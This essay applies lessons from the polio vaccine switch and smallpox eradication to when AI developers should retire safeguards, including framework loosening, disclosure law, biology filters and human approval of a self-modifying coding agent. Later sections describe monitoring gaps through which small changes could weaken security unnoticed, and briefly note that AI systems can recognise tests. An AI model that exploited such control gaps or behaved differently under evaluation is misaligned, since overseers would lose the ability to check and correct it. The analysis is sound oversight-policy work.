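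### Changes that developers do not announce

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied how often developers loosen their frameworks and whether they tell readers when they do. Zhu collected every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks. Seven developers had published at least two versions, and Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, tracing 710 commitments. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, when it applied, who had to act, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose or what would follow from a test result.

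Developers materially changed existing commitments in 306 cases. In 230 of those (75%), they weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. They also added 173 new commitments. With these included, loosening accounts for about 48% of all material changes. The frameworks were therefore growing while many existing commitments became weaker. A simple count cannot show which effect matters more, because dropping a promise to pause counts the same as dropping a minor duty to report.

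Some of the changes are easy to understand from a single phrase:

- **Google DeepMind** had set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, described as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". It dropped both the figure and the dates, leaving only "from historical rates". Its announcement said it had "sharpened" its definitions.
- **Meta** had promised not to release a model that reached its high-risk threshold. It now allows release if its safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower, and it announced this change clearly.
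- **xAI** had required its models to be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on a particular test. It replaced the number with general criteria for acceptable risk and published no account of the revision.
- **OpenAI** had promised to continue giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. Only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation remains, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's list of changes mentions this.

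DeepMind's change closely resembles what polio planners did when they asked for "high" immunity without giving a number. A threshold of twice the earlier speed is difficult to measure, but outsiders can at least argue about whether a company has reached it, while "substantially" lets the company decide almost entirely for itself.

Zhu then compared each change with the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. Eight of the twelve pairs had such an account, and the other four were all xAI's. The accounts did not announce 64% of the material changes, if a change counts as announced only when the account makes its direction clear. If any mention of the affected group of commitments counts, the figure falls to 30%.

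Developers failed to identify 70% of the loosened commitments and 52% of the strengthened ones by the strict standard, but 33% and 30% by the generous standard. Chance could easily explain the 3-point gap under the generous standard. Zhu notes that the strict result fits a theory that organisations display the rules outsiders like to see and are quieter about departing from them. Developers usually mentioned the general subject of a loosened rule but were vague about how they had changed it. The comparison also includes only 54 strengthened commitments, two of them from OpenAI.

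The coding is the study's main weakness. A Claude model made the first pass, and Zhu reviewed the disputed cases. Further Claude models checked the results, but no other person coded the changes independently. The models agreed well on which changes were material and on their direction. They agreed less on whether a developer had announced a change, and for two of the models, agreement on this fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study, but leaving out its policies lowers the share of loosened commitments only from 75% to 67%.

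Zhu does not claim that companies hid changes on purpose. Changelog writers naturally group edits by theme, and changes to individual promises can go unmentioned under a heading such as "more flexible requirements". A weaker promise also doesn't always mean a weaker safeguard, as ASL-3 shows. The study is therefore better evidence of how far the public can rely on frameworks than of how well developers protect their models.

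A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, would solve much of the problem. Anthropic has published one for most of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. That revision made 86 material changes, and Anthropic explained it at length but gave no indication of 27 of them. One of those 27 removed a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Zhu traced a later revision that had a redline, and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while the changelog and version history left two of them unclear or unmentioned.

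### What developers owe the public under the law

Frameworks began as voluntary documents, but California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish one since January 2026. A developer that materially changes its framework has thirty days to publish the new version with a justification. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own framework. A company that has promised a particular filter therefore has to rewrite its framework before removing the filter or risk a fine, but it does not have to show that the threat has fallen or ask anyone's permission.

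The effect of this duty depends on how the company words its framework. If a company promises only "adequate" protection in its framework, it may be able to drop a filter, judge the remaining protection adequate and leave the framework unchanged. Anthropic made its ASL-3 requirements less prescriptive in 2024 so that it could adapt them as its understanding improved, which is a sensible aim. But because vague promises are harder to break, the law now gives every developer a second motive for writing in general terms.

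In the European Union, developers that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must assess their framework at least every twelve months. They must send each update to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for general-purpose AI, within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. The AI Act, the law behind the code, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A developer that dropped a biology filter would still have to justify the remaining risk, which is probably the closest these rules come to a test for removing a safeguard.

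Neither California nor the EU requires a developer to list each promise it has changed and say whether the promise became stronger or weaker, though Zhu proposes such a requirement. The share of changes that companies did not announce was 60% in the three revisions before California's SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after it, but eight revisions by different companies are too few to tell whether the law made any difference.

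A legal minimum can lead a company to lower its own standard. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve. Its changelog describes this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", though the EU's code did not forbid the more frequent reviews.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, which could help the state notice that removing a safeguard had caused harm, but only if the harm came to light. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028. Zhu points out that an auditor who checks a company only against its current framework will accept every earlier loosening as the baseline, so the auditor also needs the old versions.

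The polio criteria were stricter than these laws in that planners published them before the withdrawal, and a commission outside GPEI had to certify that the wild virus was gone. An AI developer can lower a safeguard first and explain why afterwards. But California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, while nobody could penalise SAGE for going ahead with conditions unmet.

### Rules that lapse and rules that stay

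Lawmakers sometimes attach a sunset clause to a rule, which ends the rule on a set date unless they renew it. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 gave ministers emergency powers for two years, and Parliament voted every six months on whether to keep them. The clause protected people against powers that might outlast the emergency. A legislature could likewise require an AI safeguard, such as a biology filter, for two years and let the requirement lapse unless evidence supported an extension. The opposite arrangement keeps the safeguard until somebody makes a good case for removing it.

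Whether safeguards lapse or stay by default matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a regulator reviews ten safeguards and finds that three are clearly needed, two are clearly useless and five are uncertain. With a sunset clause, seven would lapse, including five that the regulator had not found unnecessary. If safeguards stayed by default, eight would remain, and users would still bear the burdens of the five uncertain ones.

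Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 protections without being sure they were needed. If it had set them to expire after a year unless tests showed they were needed, they might have lapsed in May 2026, when the evidence was still ambiguous and Anthropic's newest models were more capable than Opus 4. A sunset clause like this suits a danger that is likely to fade, such as an epidemic, but it is a poor choice for one that may grow while researchers are still measuring it, especially if removing the safeguard cannot be undone.

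The polio programme's default was at first the safer one, since countries were to keep using the trivalent vaccine until the conditions for the switch were met. Once SAGE confirmed the switch date, people who wanted to keep the vaccine had to argue for a delay, as if its use had been subject to a sunset clause.

One drawback of keeping a safeguard by default is that the developer may never ask whether it is still needed. Wrongly blocking harmless requests rarely causes a scandal, so the developer faces little pressure to review the filter. A fixed review date can prompt that review without making the safeguard lapse. By that date, the developer would publish how much misuse the filter had stopped, how much legitimate work it had blocked and what result would justify loosening it. If the evidence was still unclear, the filter would stay and the developer would set another date. Anthropic already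 publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so it could include this information there without creating a new procedure.

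## The argument from polio to AI, premise by premise

Nothing about a vaccine automatically applies to a filter on a company's servers. Anyone who wants to use the polio switch as a guide for AI needs an argument that connects the two, and the most natural one has four premises:

1. Health authorities withdrew a safeguard after experts had declared its target gone, under conditions set in advance.
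2. The withdrawal went wrong because particular conditions were missing, or because planners ignored them.
3. Those conditions matter because of features that AI safeguards share.
4. No difference between polio and AI cancels this.

The conclusion is that developers should retire AI safeguards only under conditions similar to those that mattered for polio: a search good enough to find the threat, a replacement that did everything the withdrawn vaccine did, a proven ability to stop outbreaks, a way to bring the vaccine back, and an agreed definition of failure. SAGE's five criteria did not include the last two.

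Experts had declared only the wild virus gone, so the claim that they had declared the target gone needs correcting. This makes the case more useful for AI, where people can easily mistake a narrow finding for a broader one. A developer may announce that its tests found no dangerous ability in a model, and customers may conclude that nobody can get dangerous help from it.

### When a comparison is good evidence

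Listing more similarities between polio and AI would not strengthen the argument, because many of them, such as worried experts and large sums of money, are irrelevant to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates this with the argument that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today, but the ancient planet is the better candidate for life. The extra resemblance today weakens the argument because cold makes life harder.

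In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three requirements for an argument by analogy: the two cases must share observable features, those features must be causally connected to the outcome in the known case, and the cases must not differ in anything essential to that connection. Physicists once learned a great deal by comparing heat to a fluid, for example, but Hesse thought the comparison was unacceptable because a fluid is conserved as it flows and heat turned out not to be.

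According to the encyclopedia, these requirements are too strict, partly because what counts as essential depends on the conclusion. *By Parallel Reasoning* (Bartha 2009) offers a more flexible test. Whoever makes the argument must state clearly what connects the shared features to the outcome in the first case, and must have reason to think the same connection could hold in the second. A difference defeats the argument only if it breaks that connection. A critic would therefore have to argue that whatever allowed type 2 outbreaks to grow could not allow harm from AI to grow. Pointing out that a vaccine is a biological product and a filter is software does not meet that standard.

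Nobody seems to have published a comparison between removing AI safeguards and eradicating a disease. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* lists 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, a pollutant and a nuclear weapon, but not a vaccine or an eradication campaign. It warns that a new technology always has several possible analogies, each favouring different policies. In a 2011 experiment it describes, people who read about crime as a "beast" mostly recommended tougher policing, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures resembling public health. An argument from polio could likewise make caution seem obvious just because it involves paralysed children.

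Nuclear weapons are a much more common comparison for AI. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such work point out that AI is software, is developed by private companies and changes quickly. Hatz replies that a comparison can still provide warnings about what does not work, which require less similarity than copying an institution would.

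That is right up to a point, but whether a past failure is a useful warning also depends on what caused it. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in the 1940s because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. That rejection is a useful warning only for an AI treaty that would preserve one country's lead. Likewise, the failure of the vaccine switch is a useful warning for AI safeguards only where the causes of that failure are present.

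### One case, seen in hindsight

Aristotle described arguments that go from one example to a general rule, and from the rule to a new case. In his example, Thebes suffered from making war on its neighbours the Phocians, so war against neighbours is bad, and Athens should therefore not fight its neighbour Thebes. The weak step is generalising from a single war, and the argument from polio seems to generalise from a single case in the same way.

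The switch was a single decision, but 155 countries and territories carried it out in very different conditions. Molodecky and Sutter list 15 countries with type 2 outbreak cases between January 2010 and the switch. Thirteen of them had cases again by the spring of 2024. The other two, India and Myanmar, had had three cases between them before the switch. Of the other 140 countries and territories that made the switch, at most 40 found the virus afterwards. These were not independent experiments, because the virus crossed borders, but the pattern supports the view that withdrawal was most dangerous where vaccination was already weak.

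Hindsight is a more serious worry. In 2017, *Addressing the Challenges and Opportunities of the Polio Endgame* called the switch an "unprecedented achievement", and anyone drawing a lesson for AI that year would probably have recommended a firm date and close coordination. An analyst who knows about the later outbreaks can always find an unmet condition to blame, because every large project has some.

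But some people identified the important conditions before the outbreaks grew. *Looking back at prospective modeling of outbreak response strategies* (Thompson, Kalkowska and Badizadegan, 2023) reports that a 2012 modelling study had listed prerequisites including high type 2 immunity in every country, an end to existing outbreaks and plans for emergency response. *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024* reports that several modelling groups saw immunity gaps widening before the switch, and that some African countries held extra campaigns as a result. Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens (2017) had evidence from only the first six months after the switch when they warned, in *Lessons From Globally Coordinated Cessation of Serotype 2 Oral Poliovirus Vaccine*, that a timid response would carry a high risk of uncontrolled outbreaks.

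Before the switch, however, the modellers put the chance of success at about 94%, provided that countries followed their recommendations for stopping outbreaks. This leads to a dispute over whether the withdrawal itself was a mistake or only the response to outbreaks went wrong. If only the response went wrong, the lesson for AI would be to respond better to problems, and developers could worry less about when to remove a safeguard.

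Thompson and her colleagues tested this by rerunning their model from 2017 with the immunity countries actually had at the time. They found that the recommended response could still have ended type 2 transmission, but the response countries delivered probably would not have, even if the safer vaccine nOPV2 had been available from the start.

The gap between the two responses was enormous. The modellers had recommended four to six rounds of vaccination, each reaching 80% of the targeted children, and assumed that 70% of the children missed in one round would be missed again in the next. In the worst areas, real campaigns reached about 15%, and 95% of the missed children were missed again. If c is the share reached in the first round, r is the share of missed children whom the next round also misses, and n is the number of rounds, the share that never gets the vaccine is

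(1 − c) × r^(n−1)

After four rounds this is about 7% for the recommended campaigns and 73% for the worst real ones.

Thompson and colleagues were judging their own advice, which may have been impossible to follow in the places that needed it most. A plan that requires vaccinators to reach 80% of children is little help where they can reach only 15%. The decision to withdraw the vaccine depended on countries being able to stop outbreaks. So even if the response was what failed, the ability to respond should have been a condition for withdrawal, and somebody should have tested it first.

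The dispute does change the ranking of the conditions. The modellers had not made inactivated vaccine a prerequisite, because it does little to stop transmission. GPEI put great effort into introducing the vaccine, and it protected many children, but it could not make up for weak campaigns.

### Which causes of the outbreaks exist in AI

The type 2 outbreaks grew partly because several lineages were spreading undetected. The threats that AI safeguards protect against can also go undetected, and a developer may have no sign as clear as a paralysed child to alert it. The condition that a search must be able to find the threat therefore also applies to AI, and is probably harder to meet there.

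The outbreaks also grew because each new group of children lacked gut immunity. AI users don't become more vulnerable in a similar way, but a developer's newer models are usually more capable. If a developer drops a filter this year and leaves it off its next three models, successful misuse may do more harm with each one. In both cases, a threat does more damage the later it returns, so the developer has to repeat its tests with each new model.

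The comparison fails on emergency response. Governments hesitated to use mOPV2 because emergency vaccination could itself start new outbreaks. Switching a filter back on does not create attackers, so a developer does not have that reason to hesitate.

A further cause was that nobody had agreed what would count as failure. Thompson and colleagues mention that in their simulations before the switch, countries would resume routine use of type 2 vaccine if cases passed a threshold, but GPEI never adopted such a rule. This omission had nothing to do with biology, and a company can make the same mistake just as easily.

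Developers are under pressure to remove AI safeguards too early, though not for the same reason as the polio planners. The planners may have gone ahead unprepared because the vaccine was paralysing children every year, whereas few AI safeguards do the kind of harm they are meant to prevent. But customers complain about refusals, approval prompts slow people down, and a competitor may offer a less restricted product.

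AI developers don't face the same pressure to remove a safeguard quickly, which is a reason to hold them to stricter conditions. SAGE's working group could argue that delaying the vaccine switch would paralyse more children. Keeping a biology filter for another year mostly delays some research, and that delay rarely justifies removing the filter before the developer has done the tests.

### Smallpox, where withdrawal worked

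Health authorities also withdrew the smallpox vaccine, but that disease never came back. The United States stopped vaccinating children routinely in 1972, while smallpox was still spreading in parts of Asia and Africa. The country had not had a case since 1949, but the vaccine killed several people a year. In 1968, American doctors vaccinated about 14 million people, and nine died of complications.

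Smallpox was still a threat, but American officials judged that the vaccine was doing more harm at home than the disease was likely to do. They relied on doctors to recognise an imported case and vaccinate the people around it. That year, a pilgrim brought the virus home to Yugoslavia, where it infected 175 people and killed 35. The authorities stopped the outbreak within about two months by imposing quarantines and vaccinating some 18 million people.

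The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. In May 1980 the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated and recommended that all countries stop routine vaccination, which they did over the next few years.

Two differences from polio explain much of this success. First, nearly everyone who caught smallpox developed a distinctive rash, so health workers could show villagers a picture and ask whether they had seen anyone with that rash. Two years of searching without finding a case were therefore strong evidence that the disease was gone. Second, the smallpox vaccine contained a different virus, vaccinia, which could make a vaccinated person or a close contact seriously ill but could not turn into smallpox.

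Both programmes stopped using a live vaccine after certifying that a wild virus was extinct, but only polio could spread unseen and start again from the vaccine. The comparison supports the explanation of why the switch went wrong, and it rules out the lesson that nobody should ever retire a safeguard.

The ability to resume smallpox vaccination was less secure than it looked. WHO planned to keep enough vaccine for 200 million people, but let the reserve shrink as the danger seemed to recede. Laboratories in the United States and Russia kept samples of the virus. After the 2001 terrorist attacks, American officials feared that someone might release smallpox deliberately. The government had only about 15 million doses ready, so it ordered enough for the whole population. Officials had become more worried about what people might do with the virus, though the virus itself had not changed, and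 the same can happen with AI at any time.

Smallpox vaccination had also protected against mpox, a related and usually milder disease that people can catch from animals. Experts knew about mpox in 1980 and decided it did not justify continued vaccination, though they recommended monitoring it. In parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, mpox was about 20 times as common in 2006 and 2007 as in the 1980s. In 2022 it spread to more than 100 countries.

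Ending smallpox vaccination was still right. At the old American rate of roughly one death per million first vaccinations, vaccinating the approximately 130 million children born each year would kill about 130 of them, and most of the children would never be exposed to mpox. Health workers can now offer a safer vaccine to the people most at risk. But mpox shows that a safeguard may protect against threats it was not designed for. An AI developer's filter against biological weapons, for example, might also block people looking for poisons. Before removing the filter, the developer should check what it actually blocks, including requests outside its original purpose.

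### Differences that call for more caution, or less

People who misuse AI can plan, unlike viruses, which only mutate. This calls for more caution. It also means that a developer's records may understate how many attempts would follow a safeguard's removal, a problem with no parallel in polio. Suppose a filter blocks 50 serious attempts a month. Many other people may have stopped trying because they know about the filter, and they may start again once they hear it has gone. The developer could then face 500 attempts a month, an increase it could not have predicted from its records.

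An AI system's ability to recognise a test, which a virus lacks, is another reason for caution.

AI threats do not become extinct, so no commission can certify that one has gone for good, which calls for more caution about removing safeguards permanently. But a rule that required extinction would keep every AI safeguard forever, including useless ones. A more sensible rule would let a developer remove a safeguard if the risk is low with present models and attackers, and would end that permission when either changes. Developers could then remove safeguards more often than an eradication programme could, but they would have to keep checking that the conditions still hold.

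With AI, private firms decide whether to retire a safeguard. A company may gain customers by loosening a filter, and it usually chooses the tests, interprets them and announces the result. That is a reason to involve outsiders who, like SAGE, have no product to sell. But a single company can reverse its decision without persuading 155 governments, which makes a mistake easier to correct.

The best reason to be less cautious about retiring an AI safeguard is that the developer can quickly restore it, but this is possible only while the developer controls the model. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread cheaply once their weights are released. A company about to publish a model's weights should be at least as careful as the polio planners needed to be.

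An AI developer can also test the removal of a safeguard on a small group. It could loosen a filter for 1% of users and compare them with the rest, which polio planners could not do safely because the virus spreads from one child to another. The developer therefore needs less caution when the harm stays with the user. But one user who builds a biological weapon could harm millions of people outside the trial, so keeping the trial small would reduce the chance of such an attack but not the harm it would do.

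None of these differences breaks the connection between an undetected threat, an untested response and a removal that goes badly. They do mean that some conditions have to change. The ones that still apply are roughly these:

- The developer shows that its tests would detect the danger, for example by having testers look for dangers that it has planted.
- If another defence is to take over, the developer shows that it does everything useful that the old safeguard did.
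- The developer keeps the old safeguard in working order and knows how quickly it can restore it.
- Before the removal, it decides what result would count as failure and who must then act.

Molodecky and Sutter recommend something similar for the next vaccine withdrawal, with reviews every three months and a final judgement after two years. They also want the programme to keep buying outbreak vaccine for more than five years, restarting the count after each outbreak. An AI developer could likewise maintain a retired filter until a set period had passed without a serious incident.

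### Dropping a biological-weapons filter because newer models are better trained

A developer might want to remove its filter on biological-weapons requests because it has trained its newest model to refuse them much more reliably. The threat remains, but the developer claims that a better defence has replaced the filter. Polio planners similarly hoped that inactivated vaccine would take over from the type 2 oral vaccine they withdrew, but it protected recipients against paralysis without doing much to stop the virus from spreading.

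Suppose the old model's training stopped 99% of determined attempts and the filter caught 98% of the rest, so one attempt in 5,000 succeeded. If the new model's training stops 99.9% and the filter is removed, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. That is five times as many as before, even though the new training lets through only a tenth as many attempts as the old training did.

The calculation assumes that the filter works as well on attempts that get past the training as on other attempts. If the same tricks tend to get past both, the filter may have caught only half of those attempts, and one in 200 would have succeeded against the old model. The new model without a filter would then be five times as safe as the old model with one. The developer can measure how many the filter catches by running it on a large set of attacks that got past the training.

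Even that would not be enough, because a newer model can probably give more useful help, so each successful misuse may be more dangerous. The developer can also update a filter within hours of finding a new trick, while retraining the model takes much longer. The polio experience is enough to show that better training alone doesn't justify removing the filter. The developer would need to show that the training does everything the filter does, and that the developer could notice if this turned out to be wrong. Otherwise it should improve the filter, or exempt the scientists it can identify.

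Even if the developer met those conditions, it would still have to decide how much extra risk of an epidemic to accept in return for easier research. The polio planners' experience is no guide to that choice, because they were comparing one risk of children being paralysed with another.

### Easing restrictions for distressed users after reports fall

A second developer has made its chatbot cautious with users who seem distressed. Reports of harmful conversations have fallen from 400 a month to 100, and the developer wants to relax the restrictions.

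The fall from 400 reports to 100 could mean that fewer users are being harmed, or that fewer harmed users report it. If one harmed user in 50 used to send a report, but only one in 200 does now because the developer moved the reporting button to a less obvious place, both figures imply about 20,000 harmed users. Polio programmes checked for lapses in reporting, though imperfectly, by confirming that each district kept reporting paralysis from other causes. The developer could review a random sample of conversations, with suitable privacy protections, and compare it with a sample from before the fall.

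If the sample confirms that harm has fallen, the restrictions may be the reason, and relaxing them could bring the harm back. Similarly, a low number of polio cases in a well-vaccinated country does not show that the country can stop vaccinating.

The polio record shows that falling reports alone cannot justify the change, but that doesn't mean the restrictions should stay. A chatbot that ends a conversation or repeats a helpline number may leave a desperate person feeling more alone. If so, this would be one of the few AI safeguards that cause the harm they are supposed to prevent, and keeping it could be as hard to defend as keeping the type 2 vaccine seemed in 2015.

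A careful trial of the change would be better evidence than anything in the history of polio, but it would have to be large. If one user in 10,000 comes to serious harm each month and the change raises this by half, groups of 100,000 would have about 10 and 15 cases, a difference that could easily be chance. Groups of a million would have about 100 and 150, and the difference would be clear. The developer would also need a rule for stopping early, and would have to decide whether it is acceptable to try this on people who may be suicidal. Psychiatrists and medical ethicists know far more about that than anyone can learn from the polio vaccine switch.

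### Ending human approval after a year without incident

The third developer uses an AI agent to change its own software. A person has had to approve each important action. Nothing has gone wrong for a year, and the staff want to stop requiring approval.

The agent went a year without incident while the safeguard was in place, so the developer should first check which actions the reviewers rejected. If they rejected 40 of 20,000 proposed actions because those would have done damage, the agent came close to causing 40 incidents. If they rejected none, either the agent is very reliable or the reviewers have stopped reading the proposals.

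The developer can tell these apart by planting harmful actions among the agent's real ones. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted actions, they catch about 60% of harmful actions. Their 40 real rejections would then suggest that the agent proposed about 67 harmful actions and that 27 got through, perhaps with effects nobody has noticed yet. Overlooking those 27 would repeat the mistake polio planners made about silent lineages, but a company could check for it in only a few weeks.

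Without prior approval, the developer depends on monitoring to catch mistakes afterwards. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to model how a typical AI company might control coding agents inside its own systems. They identify a 30-minute monitoring delay as one weakness. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time. They also note that code reviewers check individual changes, so a series of small, reasonable changes could gradually weaken the company's security without any reviewer seeing the overall effect.

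Carlucci and colleagues found that the published rules name someone who may widen the use of an AI system but nobody who may narrow it. Companies may have someone who can narrow it without saying so. GPEI had a similar gap after the switch. The developer in this example should name someone who can bring approvals back without first persuading the staff who wanted to end them. It should also keep enough trained reviewers to handle those approvals.

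The year without incident is therefore too weak a reason to end all approvals. The polio switch is no guide to which approvals to end first, because it removed the type 2 component for every child who received the new vaccine. A software company can be more selective. It could let the agent edit a draft without approval if staff can restore it with one command, and still require a person's approval before the agent deletes customer records or changes its own access rights.
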